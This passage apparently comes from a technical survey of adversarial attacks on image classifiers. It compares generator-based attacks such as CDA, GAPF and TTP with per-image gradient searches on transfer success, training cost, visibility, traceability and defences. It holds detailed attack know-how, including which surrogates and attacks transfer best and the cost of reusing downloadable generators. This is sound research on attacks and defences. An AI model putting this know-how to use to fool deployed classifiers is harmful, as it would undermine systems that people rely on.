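| 8 | Logit | 44.5 | 46.8 | 92.6 | 87.0 |

TTP's lead in the standard setting, with one surrogate and a budget of 16, is only four to six points. The Logit attack beats TTP with four surrogates, and matches or beats it at a budget of 8. As in the untargeted tests, halving the budget hurts the generator more than the gradient attack. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable parts of the target class, which needs a larger budget.

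So the step-count argument explains most of the gap that TTP's paper reported, but it doesn't hold for every surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, 300 steps of the Logit attack succeeded on 11.2% of images against ResNet-50, whereas TTP reached 45.9% against the same victim with VGG-19 as the surrogate. These figures come from different tests, with random targets for the Logit attack and ten fixed ones for TTP. That difference probably explains little of the gap, since the Logit attack's success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 72.5% with random targets and 75.9% with TTP's ten.

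Inception-v3 is an even worse surrogate for the Logit attack, which never succeeded on more than 5.3% of images when using it. Similarly, in C-GSP's test on all 1,000 classes, the Logit attack averaged 2.0% success after 300 steps on Inception-v3, against 29.1% for C-GSP. Extra steps close the gap with generators when the surrogate has shortcut connections, as ResNet and DenseNet do, but generators keep a large lead with the older architectures.

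### Targeted attacks in 2026

All the per-image attacks in the targeted half of the 2026 benchmark take 300 steps, so the comparison should be fairer than TTP's original one. The columns are the same as in the untargeted table.

| Attack | Kind | Benchmark average | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | per image | 14.8 | 19.6 | 10.8 |
| AIM | generator | 23.2 | 36.9 | 22.5 |
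| TTP | generator | 29.9 | 52.3 | 24.7 |
| CFM | per image | 37.7 | 54.7 | 42.4 |
| Everywhere | per image | 41.3 | 60.5 | 49.1 |
| M3D | generator | 46.8 | 76.0 | 51.3 |
| L2T | per image | 56.6 | 82.8 | 73.7 |

CFM randomly mixes features from clean images into the surrogate's features during the search. The Everywhere attack splits the image into many small regions and tries to put the target into each one. Both beat TTP and AIM but lose to M3D. L2T does best, beating M3D by 22 points on transformers, although it was designed for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best of the attacks that transform the image, but L2T beats it on every ordinary victim model in their own results.

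AIM does worse than TTP here, although it beat TTP by 21 points in its own paper with a ResNet-152 surrogate.

The Logit attack's 14.8% may not be evidence against Zhao, Liu and Larson's claim about the value of extra steps, because the attack seems to have done badly for another reason. It succeeds on only 57.2% of images against ResNet-50, its own surrogate, where L2T reaches 100%. It transfers to VGG-16 on 22.8% of images, compared with 62.7% in the original paper with the same surrogate architecture, budget and number of steps. One possible cause is that the benchmark's default setup adds only momentum to attacks of this kind, which would leave out DI. Another is the choice of ResNet-50 weights. The logit loss doesn't lower the other classes' scores, so on some networks the target's score may rise without overtaking them.

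The results for L2T, CFM and Everywhere support the original argument better than the Logit attack's score does. Each runs for 300 steps while varying the image or the features, much as DI does, and each transfers better than TTP.

The generators' figures are also uncertain. TTP and M3D do slightly worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which again suggests a different surrogate. The target labels supplied with the 1,000 images also vary from image to image. Per-image attacks can follow these labels, but TTP and M3D would need a separate generator for each target class. If the benchmark tested them on only a handful of classes, as their own papers did, the two kinds of attack faced different targets.

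### Searching inside a generative model

Some attacks use a generative model but still search separately for each image. They start from an image model that someone else has trained to produce realistic pictures. Its encoder $E$ turns the clean image into a compact code $z$, called a latent, and its decoder $D$ turns a latent back into an image. The attack leaves both networks alone and adjusts the latent:

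$$\max_{z}\; J\big(f(D(z)),\, y\big), \qquad \text{starting from } z = E(x)$$

The gradient passes back through the surrogate and then through the decoder, so the attack needs the surrogate for every new image, as I-FGSM does. Like a generator, it produces its changes with a neural network, which tends to change shape and texture coherently rather than alter single pixels independently. However, this network was trained to make pictures rather than to fool classifiers. The search itself doesn't limit how much any pixel changes, so the attack needs an extra penalty or a projection to keep the image close to the original.

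DiffAttack searches a diffusion model's latent space for each image. Its loss also rewards fooling the diffusion model and keeping that model's self-attention maps (its record of which parts of the image relate to which) similar to those for the clean image, to preserve the layout. Latent Transfer Attack, from 2026, also searches a pretrained model's latent space for each image.

In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, DiffAttack averages 48.2%. It scores 41.7% on transformers, about level with DI, and 49.9% on convolutional victims, 15 points behind DI. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to DiffAttack prioritising changes that are hard to see. On these figures, a pretrained image model is no substitute for training a generator to fool a classifier.

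### Comparing across categories

The benchmark lists DiffAttack under generation-based attacks, although an attacker would use it like a gradient attack, so the categories are partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues warn that direct comparisons across their categories may mislead, because methods from different categories can be combined. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well attacks from different categories work together.

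DRA improves the surrogate and GAPF trains a generator against one, so an attacker could train a GAPF generator against DRA's surrogate. The benchmark doesn't include that combination, but M3D's results suggest it could work, since training its two surrogates to disagree raised its generator's success rate by 13 points. Generators can also borrow techniques from per-image attacks, as GE-AdvGAN already does by training its generator with an image transformation first used in one.

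The warning matters less for the choice between a generator and a per-image search, because an attacker will usually pick one or the other for a given image. A fair test would give both attacks the same surrogate and budget, and let the per-image search run until further steps stopped helping. The first benchmark gives the two attacks different surrogates. The second limits untargeted searches to 10 steps and probably mixes surrogates too.

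## Why do generator-made perturbations transfer?

The benchmarks compare complete attacks, which differ in their losses, surrogates and training data as well as in whether they use a generator. An explanation of why generator-made perturbations transfer must separate the effects of these factors.

### Fitting many images at once

The usual explanation is regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting quirks specific to its training examples. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which introduced PDCL, attributes generators' transferability to learning from a whole data distribution instead of fitting individual images. A generator trained on many images gains very little from a pattern that works on only one of them.

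The effect of longer optimization fits this account. In Dong and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM transferred worse with more steps, whereas CDA transferred better to ordinary classifiers with more passes through the training images. But Xie and colleagues describe iterative attacks as overfitting to the surrogate's parameters, and a generator is also trained against only one surrogate, so it could overfit in the same way. This account must therefore also assume that one network's quirks tend to be specific to a few images.

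The supplement to GAPF comes closest to a direct test. Nakka and Salzmann used the feature separation loss both in PGD, run separately on each image for 10 steps of size 2, and to train their usual generator for one pass through 1.2 million ImageNet images. Both methods used the same surrogates, perturbation budget (10) and 5,000 test images. Averaged over 20 pairs of surrogate and unseen victim, the fooling rate was 41.8% for PGD and 86.8% for the generator. The generator's rate was higher on every pair, by between 16 and 66 points. PGD still fooled the surrogates themselves on at least 94.1% of images, so it had little difficulty optimizing the loss.

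However, this was a weak version of PGD, with few steps, no momentum and no input diversity. The loss may also be poorly suited to per-image search. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the 23-attack benchmark, found that a per-image attack using only a feature loss did no better than plain PGD on convolutional victims. FIA, which used 50 steps and 30 randomly masked copies of each image, did far better, averaging 94.3% on the three convolutional victims at a budget of 16. That was only five points behind GAPF, although the two attacks had different surrogates. Much of the 45-point gap in the supplement may therefore come from the choice of per-image attack.

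The experiment also changes two things at once. The generator learns from many images, and it produces the perturbation with a convolutional network instead of setting each pixel freely. Such a network might tend to produce repeating patterns even if it were trained on a single image.

A generator doesn't seem to need close to a million training images to fool a classifier on new images. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained generators against ResNet-50 on different numbers of ImageNet images, and 100 were enough for a high fooling rate on the validation set. But they measured this only on the surrogate, ResNet-50, so the result doesn't show how many images a generator needs for its perturbations to transfer to other models.

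Per-image attacks can get regularisation from other sources. CFM mixes in features from other clean images, which Wang and colleagues describe as a strong form of regularisation. If regularisation is the main reason generator-made perturbations transfer, a per-image search with enough of it should match a generator. The 2026 benchmark is consistent with this, since OPS, which uses many altered copies of each image, outperforms GAPF.

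### Nearly the same pattern on every image

Fitting many images might also push a generator towards a universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can fool a classifier on most images, and that such patterns transfer well between networks. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* calls its CDA generator "instance-agnostic", although it takes the image as input.

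Zhao and colleagues found that CDA adds nearly the same pattern to different images, and that almost all of the 5,000 perturbed images are labelled "harp". A NeurIPS reviewer had seen labels similarly concentrated on "Jigsaw Puzzle", so the dominant class seems to depend on the particular generator. Gradient attacks that rely on momentum or input diversity spread their wrong labels much more evenly. But per-image attacks that disrupt features or modify the surrogate also produce concentrated labels, so this isn't unique to generators.

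Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 24 attacks had made a given perturbation. It identified every perturbation from GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA, and 94% of TTP's, but only 18% of PGD's. This is limited evidence that the generators add a fixed pattern, because an attack can leave a recognisable texture and still arrange it differently on each image. The network also identified 98% of the perturbations from MI-FGSM, which optimises each one separately.

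The correlation between the perturbations that one generator adds to different images would directly measure how similar those perturbations are. Zhao and colleagues show this similarity for CDA only through example pictures. In Weng and colleagues' pictures, the pattern differs between flat and textured areas of the image, which suggests that generators adapt somewhat to the image.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, measured how far a trained attack depends on its input. Their method, RHP, passes the surrogate's gradient through a tiny trainable module that reshapes it into bands. The module has 12 parameters plus two for each band. When they trained it on 5,000 or 45,000 images, its output hardly depended on the gradient it received, although the loss had no term favoring a universal pattern. With four training images, the output still depended on the gradient. Li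 and colleagues attribute the near-universal output to underfitting, because such a small module can't learn a different output for each of thousands of images. A standard generator has far more capacity, so its output may depend more on its input.

Their ablation also shows that learning may contribute little to an attack's success. The figures are increases in the error rate of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16.

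| Perturbation | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| DI with momentum, per image | 10.8 |
| Bands with random signs | 14.0 |
| Bands optimised directly as one fixed pattern | 19.4 |
| Module trained on random noise to give one fixed pattern | 19.3 |
| RHP | 24.6 |

Random bands outperformed a per-image gradient attack and were more than half as effective as RHP. Against this victim, the pattern's coarse structure matters a great deal, however the pattern is produced. Li and colleagues attribute RHP's lead over the other fixed patterns to the fact that its module starts out passing on the surrogate's gradient unchanged.

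A perturbation doesn't transfer well just because it is universal. At a budget of 10, the original universal perturbation computed on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 47.0% of images, while a CDA generator trained on ImageNet against ResNet-152 fooled it on 95.4%.

### The perturbation as a feature of its own

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) suggest why a fixed pattern might transfer. They ran an image, a perturbation and their sum through VGG-19 separately and compared the logits. If the sum's logits correlate more strongly with the perturbation's than with the image's, the perturbation dominates the classifier's response.

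They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the logits for the sum of the two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with the logits for the first and 0.19 with those for the second, and the classifier gave the sum the first photograph's label. When they repeated this with 1,000 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs in 445 of them. In 96% of those 445 pairs, the label came from the photograph with the higher correlation.

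For a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the network's output for the perturbed image followed its output for the perturbation alone, and had almost no correlation with its output for the original image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation acts as a feature and the image as noise. When PGD made a perturbation for a single image, the network responded to the perturbation alone as noise, and the attack worked only in combination with that image. It seems plausible that a pattern the surrogate recognises without the image would transfer to another network better than one that depends on interacting with a particular image.

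This account explains two earlier results. If the images are only background noise, it shouldn't matter much which images the attacker trains on, and CDA and GAPF lose little effectiveness when trained on comics or paintings. A pattern that has to overpower the image should become less effective when the budget shrinks, as TTP did in the comparison with the Logit attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports the same weakness in C-GSP.

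But Zhang and colleagues tested fixed patterns rather than the output of an image-dependent generator, and the dominance was weaker for untargeted patterns, the kind that CDA and GAPF most resemble. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that targeted universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than per-image ones, but contain much less of the signal that helps a classifier generalise. If transfer depended mainly on that signal, per-image perturbations ought to transfer better than universal ones.

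*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) attributes the dominance of such small patterns to classifiers' sensitivity to fine detail. This explanation fits CDA's results on ordinary classifiers, where blurring the perturbations weakened them, but not on adversarially trained ones, where blurring made them more effective.

### Shared textures

Nakka and Salzmann attribute transfer to similar texture filters in the middle layers of different networks. In their supplement, the filters that GAPF disrupts most in ResNet-152 and VGG-16 respond to similar-looking textures. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAPF fools VGG-16 on 99.1% of images. The labels that Zhao and colleagues recorded also suggest textures. CDA's most common label was "harp", followed by "tile roof" and "window screen", while BIA's most common labels included "quilt", "maze" and "wool". In Li and colleagues' experiments,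 a perturbation built on a grid most often produced the labels "quilt", "shower curtain" and "container ship", which all tend to have grid-like patterns.

Classifiers that rely less on texture should then be harder to fool, and Weng and colleagues' results allow a rough test. They trained generators with six losses against an ordinary ResNet-50. At a budget of 10, the average fooling rate was 90% on that network, 72% on a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and repainted photographs, and 53% on one trained only on repainted ones. With the architecture unchanged, the fooling rate falls as reliance on texture falls. Still, the attack changes about half of the last network's predictions, so either that network still relies on some textures or the perturbation disrupts other things too.

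The textures in the perturbations can't come mainly from the training images. Naseer and colleagues point out that chest X-rays contain little texture, yet GAPF generators trained on X-rays against ImageNet classifiers fool unseen victim classifiers on more than half of the images. The surrogate's filters are a more likely source.

Researchers don't agree on which layers are most alike across networks. Hashemi and colleagues compared networks' average activation maps using a measure of image similarity. Between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the score was 0.57 at the first layer, 0.17 at the second and 0.01 by the fifth. Nakka and Salzmann used another measure, CKA, and got high scores for the middle layers. Both results can be right, because the first measure compares activations position by position, while CKA compares how similar the images in a set are to one another in each layer.

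Transfer between two networks can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. GAPF generators trained against Inception-v3 fool VGG-16 on 98.7% of images, while those trained against VGG-16 fool Inception-v3 on only 46.6%. Similarity between the networks can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions, so something about the surrogate or the victim individually must account for it.

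Shared filters also don't explain some of the results on transformers. If transformers lack the texture filters that convolutional networks share, GAPF should do badly on them, as it did in NAT's tests at a budget of 10. But in the 23-attack benchmark, at a budget of 16, GAPF did well on ViT, and CDA did even better.

Shared textures alone also can't explain why a generator's perturbations transfer better than PGD's when both use the same loss. Both attacks disrupt the same layer of the same surrogate, so both can use the same textures. The generator must be better at finding the ones that transfer, perhaps because a repeated texture is one of the few patterns that work on every image.

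### What the loss contributes and what the generator contributes

Replacing GAP's loss with GAPF's raised the generator's average fooling rate by 13 points. The gap between the generator and PGD was much larger, at 45 points, but its size depends on how weak the PGD attack was.

Weng and colleagues' main comparison is better controlled. For each of six losses, they trained both one fixed pattern, by adjusting its pixels directly, and a generator that takes the image as input. They trained each on 20,000 ImageNet images for five passes, at a budget of 10. The table gives fooling rates in per cent, averaged over four unseen convolutional classifiers.

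| Loss | ResNet-50, fixed pattern | ResNet-50, generator | VGG-19, fixed pattern | VGG-19, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.9 | 77.6 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Relativistic cross-entropy | 61.5 | 74.1 | 50.7 | 60.1 |
| Least likely class | 57.3 | 70.5 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Logit margin | 57.0 | 76.1 | 43.6 | 49.3 |
| Cosine similarity of logits | 71.3 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 56.8 |
| Activation strength | 35.1 | 73.7 | 45.3 | 47.3 |

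Both columns for each surrogate show methods that learn from many images, so that alone can't explain the generator's lead. With ResNet-50, the generator gains 17 points on average, and the choice of loss matters much less than for a fixed pattern. With VGG-19, the generator gains only four points on average and does seven points worse with the cosine loss. Excluding VGG-16, the victim most like VGG-19, reduces the average gain to two points.

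So the generator's contribution depends on both the surrogate and the loss. The generator adapts to each image and also produces the pattern with a network, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the gain. Li and colleagues' ablation separates the two for their tiny module. Optimising the bands directly gave almost the same result as training the module to produce one fixed pattern (19.4 and 19.3), so using a network made almost no difference there.

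### An experiment that would settle it

A controlled experiment would vary separately how the attack produces a perturbation and how many images it has to work on.

| | Fitted to one image | One pattern for many images | A new pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels adjusted directly | PGD | universal perturbation | not possible without a new search |
| Generator | generator trained on that image alone | GAP's universal variant | GAP's image-dependent variant, CDA, GAPF |

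Every attack would use the same surrogate, loss, budget and projection, and would run until its transfer to a separate set of classifiers stopped improving. The comparison would include both plain PGD and a version with momentum and input diversity. The attacks in the last two columns would train on the same image sets, ranging from ten to a million images. The final victims would include transformers, and the experimenters would repeat each run with several random starts, since retraining can change a fooling rate by many percentage points.

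If transfer depends mainly on learning from many images, the directly optimized universal pattern should transfer about as well as the generators, and a generator trained on one image should do no better than PGD. If the generator's bias toward certain patterns matters more, the single-image generator should beat PGD. To test whether a generator adapts its perturbations to each image, experimenters could add the perturbation made for one image to another. If the fooling rate hardly changed, the perturbations would be universal in practice, even though the generator takes the image as input.

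## What does a generator attack cost in data, computation and visibility?

A per-image search needs only a surrogate and the picture to alter, while a generator must first be trained, which also takes a collection of images and computing time. Most generators also change the picture more than a plain per-image search does within the same perturbation budget.

### Training images

The table lists the image collections that four methods used for training.

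| Method | Training images |
|---|---|
| CDA | 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images, 10,000 chest X-rays or 1.2 million ImageNet photographs |
| GAPF | 80,000 paintings, 40,000 comics images, 8,000 to 10,000 chest X-rays or 1.2 million ImageNet photographs |
| TTP | 50,000 ImageNet photographs, plus 1,300 of the target class for each generator |
| C-GSP | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, 82,000 MS-COCO photographs or 50,000 comics images |

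The table does not include the data used to train the surrogate, which is usually an ImageNet classifier. That classifier was trained on over a million labelled photographs, but the attacker can download it already trained.

The largest collections are probably bigger than an untargeted attack needs. Weng and colleagues found that 100 images were enough to fool the surrogate itself. To measure how many it takes to fool other classifiers, Nakka and Salzmann trained GAP, CDA and GAPF generators against SqueezeNet on varying numbers of ImageNet photographs, then attacked four unseen convolutional classifiers at a perturbation budget of 10. For all three methods, the gains levelled off at around 5,000 images, less than half a per cent of ImageNet. GAPF outperformed the other two at every training-set size. They tested only one surrogate, so the number may differ for others.

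Targeted attacks may need more data. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP against Inception-v3 on each of three image collections and tested it on DenseNet-201, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The average success rate was 78.3% with ImageNet, 68.6% with MS-COCO and 61.6% with comics. They attribute ImageNet's better result to its greater diversity, but the collections differ in subject and style as well as size, so the comparison can't show how many images C-GSP needs. A generator trained on images of random noise did badly even against its own surrogate.

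### Training time and time per image

Computation depends less on the number of images than on how many times the generator goes through them. The last column of the next table counts the perturbed images that the surrogate processes during training. TTP perturbs an augmented copy of every source image as well as the original, so its count is twice the number of source images multiplied by the number of passes.

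| Generator | Training set | Passes through the set | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 80,000 paintings | 10 | 800,000 |
| GAPF | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 1 | 1.2 million |
| TTP, one target class | 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 20 | 2 million |
| TGAF, eight target classes | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 10 | 12 million |
| C-GSP | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | not reported | unknown |

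The papers on CDA, TTP, C-GSP and TGAF report neither training time nor hardware, and Nakka and Salzmann leave such details of GAPF to a supplement. NAT allows a rough estimate. Nakka and Alahi ran their experiments on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and their short training runs took 15 minutes for 3.125% of ImageNet. If each run used one card and saw each image once, a full pass through ImageNet would take eight hours. At that rate, CDA's 800,000 perturbed paintings would take about five hours. CDA probably takes longer, because it runs the whole surrogate, whereas NAT stops at a middle layer.

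For the attack itself, Yang and colleagues give times in milliseconds per image.

| Attack | Steps | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 130 | 185 |
| DI with momentum | 20 | 260 | 370 |
| Logit | 300 | 3,900 | 5,550 |
| CDA or C-GSP | one generator pass | 15 | 10 |

The generators are about 9 to 19 times faster than MI-FGSM and 260 to 555 times faster than the Logit attack. They are faster because they need only one pass, which takes roughly as long as one step of a gradient attack.

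The gradient attacks' times are exact multiples of 13 or 18.5 milliseconds, which suggests that Yang and colleagues multiplied a single per-step measurement by the number of steps. That would underestimate the time for attacks that compute several gradients per step. For example, they list the same 130 milliseconds for SI with momentum as for MI-FGSM, although SI averages gradients over several scaled copies of the image. In the 23-attack benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran DI for 50 steps with five copies per step, or 250 gradient computations per image.

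### When does training pay for itself?

Training pays off once the attacker has altered enough images for the time saved on each to add up to the training cost:

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{gen}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used for training, $c_{\text{search}}$ is the compute used for a per-image search, and $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the compute used to run the generator on one image.

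Since hardware varies, it helps to count in surrogate passes, where one pass takes an image forward through the surrogate and brings the gradient back. A search with $T$ steps costs $T$ passes per image. Training CDA on paintings costs $10 \times 80{,}000 = 800{,}000$ passes, if the generator's own work is ignored for now. The same computation would pay for:

- 10-step attacks on 80,000 images
- attacks with 250 gradient computations, like the benchmark's version of DI, on 3,200 images
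- 300-step attacks on about 2,700 images

For researchers who test on the 1,000 competition images, training a generator takes more computation than the generator saves, even when the alternative is a 300-step search for each image. An attacker who wants to alter a million images would save much more computation than the training takes.

This count favours the generator because it leaves out three kinds of computation, the largest of which is the generator's own forward and backward passes. Going by the times for Inception-v3, the forward pass takes 15 milliseconds. The backward pass usually takes about twice as long, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the activations. Together they take about 45 milliseconds, or 3.5 surrogate passes. With ResNet-152, they take about 1.6 surrogate passes.

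The second use of computation is running the surrogate on clean images. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* compares the surrogate's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, so each training image also needs a forward run without a gradient, which is about half a surrogate pass. GAPF also runs the surrogate on both images, but stops both runs at a middle layer. An attacker could avoid most of this extra computation by storing the clean outputs, since the surrogate never changes.

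With both computations included, each training image takes about five surrogate passes with Inception-v3 and three with ResNet-152. Compared with a 10-step attack, the break-even point rises from 80,000 images to about 450,000 with Inception-v3 and 260,000 with ResNet-152. Compared with a 300-step attack, it rises from 2,700 images to about 13,000 and 8,000, respectively. These rough estimates suggest that the simple count is too low by a factor of three to six.

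Generator attacks also require tuning. A CDA attacker has to choose when to stop training, and a GAPF attacker has to choose a layer. Tuning can take a lot of computation. NAT's 512 short runs add up to 16 passes through ImageNet, and training the best 40 generators in full adds another 40 passes if each takes one. At eight hours per pass, the total is about 450 hours on one card.

An attacker who wants only one NAT generator could skip 39 of the full runs, but might not pick the best one. The generator for channel 250 ranked first after the short runs and later averaged a fooling rate of 60.6% over the 41 victims, while the generator for channel 391 ranked sixth and averaged 64.4%. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on the surrogate instead, the one for channel 329 came first and averaged 56.4%. Nearly all 512 generators fooled the surrogate, so results on it did not predict well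 which would transfer. Even so, 56.4% is well above GAPF's 44.6% in the same test.

For some purposes, much of TTP's 20-pass training schedule may be unnecessary, because TTP already outperformed GAP and CDA after one pass. GAPF's result with 5,000 images doesn't show a similar reduction in computation, because an attacker with fewer images may have to go through them more often.

An attacker can skip training by downloading a finished generator, which saves time from the first image if it covers the attacker's target class. Besides the pretrained CDA generators, Naseer and colleagues offer TTP generators for ten target classes, trained against groups of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers. For ResNet-50, they offer generators for 100 classes.

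### The cost of more target classes

A TTP generator serves one target class, so the attacker must train a separate generator for each class. In each training step, Naseer and colleagues run the surrogate on the perturbed image, its perturbed augmented copy and a photograph of the target class. Only the first two passes need gradients. Counting just those, training one generator takes 2 million surrogate passes, the same as 300-step attacks on about 6,700 images. Training generators for 1,000 classes takes 2 billion passes, and the attacker would need to alter about 6,700 images per class before the generators saved computation over 300-step attacks.

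One might expect a multi-target generator to be much cheaper, but with eight classes the saving is small. Liu and colleagues trained TGAF for ten passes through ImageNet, which is 12 million surrogate passes. Eight TTP generators take 16 million. TGAF's break-even point against a 300-step search is 40,000 images in all, or 5,000 per class. (This leaves out the single run of Stable Diffusion per class, which adds little.)

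Sharing each generator among more classes saves much more computation but lowers the success rate. C-GSP uses 20 generators for all of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues don't report how long they trained each one, but if it took ten passes through ImageNet, as with TGAF, the total would be 240 million surrogate passes. That is less than an eighth of the passes needed for 1,000 TTP generators, and the attacker would make up for the training computation after about 800 images per class.

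Counting attacked images also leaves out how often the attacks succeed. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the Logit attack made VGG-16 predict the chosen class for 1.5% of images, or one success for every 20,000 surrogate passes. At that rate, the 12 million passes needed to train an eight-class generator would produce only 600 successes. C-GSP succeeded on 45.0% of images in the same test, so it would need about 1,300 images to reach 600 successes. But with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the Logit attack succeeded on 62.7% of images against VGG-16, and 12 million passes would produce about 25,000 successes. An attacker with a good surrogate therefore has much less reason to train a generator.

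### One generator at several budgets

An attacker can also use one generator at several perturbation budgets by changing only the clipping. A per-image search would normally start again for each budget, so attacking the same images at three budgets cuts the break-even point to about a third.

Training a new generator for each perturbation budget is unlikely to help. Zhao and colleagues' GAP generators did best when trained with budgets of 8 to 16, even when the test budget was larger.

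One possible reason is that a generator with a large training budget can fool the surrogate with almost any strong pattern, so its loss does little to steer it toward patterns that also fool other models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the usual training budget of 10 is optimal. Their experiment supports a budget near 10, but they tested 8 and 12 rather than 10 itself, and only with GAP.

Reusing a generator doesn't preserve its success rate. When the perturbation budget dropped from 16 to 8, the success rate of C-GSP's attacks transferred from Inception-v3 fell from 61.9% to 36.1% against VGG-16 and from 49.6% to 16.3% against ResNet-152. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the generator for each budget.

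### How visible are the changes?

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can look very different, because the budget doesn't limit how many colour values change. Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks in their benchmark with several other measures, including these four:

- **Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR)** depends on the mean squared change, MSE, and equals $10 \log_{10}(\max(x)^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, where $\max(x)$ is the image's highest colour value. Higher means a smaller change, and halving every change adds about 6.
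- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares brightness, contrast and local structure in the two images. It is 1 if they are identical.
- **Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS)** compares the activations of a neural network, here AlexNet, for the two images. It is 0 if they are identical.
- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** compares two whole sets of images. It takes Inception-v3's late activations for each set, summarises them by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes $\|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2\sqrt{\Sigma\Sigma'})$. It is 0 if the two summaries are identical.

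The table gives results at a budget of 16, with the per-image attacks first.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 48 |
| FIA | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 140 |
| IAA | 26.5 | 0.671 | 0.205 | 145 |
| GAP | 25.2 | 0.611 | 0.285 | 146 |
| TTP | 25.8 | 0.678 | 0.270 | 210 |
| GAPF | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.250 | 215 |
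| BIA | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 230 |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

All five generators change the image more than PGD does on every measure. CDA's PSNR of 24.2 is close to the lowest possible, 24.05, which an attack would reach if it moved every colour value by the full 16 in an image with a maximum value of 255. CDA's PSNR corresponds to a typical change of 15.7, compared with 10 for PGD, whose PSNR is 28.1. CDA therefore uses nearly the whole budget almost everywhere.

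TGAF uses the tanh projection, which can leave many values well inside the budget. Liu and colleagues report a PSNR of 28.0 for both TGAF and CGNC, about the same as PGD's, though the comparison with PGD is imprecise because the test images differ.

Zhao and colleagues call generators the most perceptible kind of attack. The FID scores support this best, but the other measures are less clear. MI-FGSM has lower PSNR and SSIM and higher LPIPS than GAP, GAPF and TTP, so it distorts the image more by those three measures.

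FID is also a questionable measure of visibility here because it relies on the activations of Inception-v3, a classifier the attacks are meant to fool. PGD and DI are almost identical on the other three measures, but DI's FID is twice as high, and DI fools Inception-v3 far more often than PGD. A high FID may therefore partly reflect a successful attack rather than a change that people would notice.

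CDA's extreme FID probably has another cause too, since GAPF fools Inception-v3 slightly more often but has only a fifth of CDA's FID. CDA's pattern hardly varies between images, so the activations probably all shift in much the same direction. Their mean then shifts by the full amount, whereas shifts in different directions would partly cancel out. CDA's uniformity therefore raises its FID, though someone looking at a single picture couldn't see that uniformity.

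Zhao and colleagues didn't ask people to look for the changes. They also compared the attacks at the same budget, although success rates differ greatly. An attacker would want to know which attack is least visible at a given success rate, and the table doesn't show this.

### Tracing a perturbation to its generator

Another risk for the attacker is that a uniform pattern can reveal which attack was used. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify attacks from their perturbations, using only 400 examples of each attack. It correctly identified nearly all the perturbations made by generators.

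The network also rarely mistook a per-image attack for a generator attack, attributing four of 1,900 per-image perturbations to TTP and none to the other generators. Per-image attacks were often harder to tell apart, and the network confused several input-augmentation attacks with one another.

These results would be hard to reproduce in practice. The network took the perturbation alone as input, and an investigator would need to subtract the clean image to recover that exactly. It also chose from a fixed list of attacks, and its training and test examples came from the same generators. It may have learned to recognise those particular generators rather than their methods, in which case it could miss a GAPF generator trained against another surrogate.

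Even so, reusing a generator makes it easier to trace, because every picture it alters may carry the same kind of pattern. An investigator who identifies one altered picture could link it to the rest. An attacker who downloads a generator doesn't have to train one, but an investigator can download the same generator and learn its pattern in advance.

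## Which victims resist generator attacks?

Adversarial training against L∞ perturbations is the most dependable defence against generator attacks, but it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Networks that clean the image before classification stop some generators almost completely and others hardly at all.

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran the five generators in their 23-attack benchmark against nine defences. The table gives success rates in per cent at a budget of 16, with PGD for comparison. The first column gives the error on clean images, because defended classifiers mislabel some of those too.

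| Defence | No attack | PGD | GAP | CDA | GAPF | BIA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 10.9 | 100.0 | 85.1 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |
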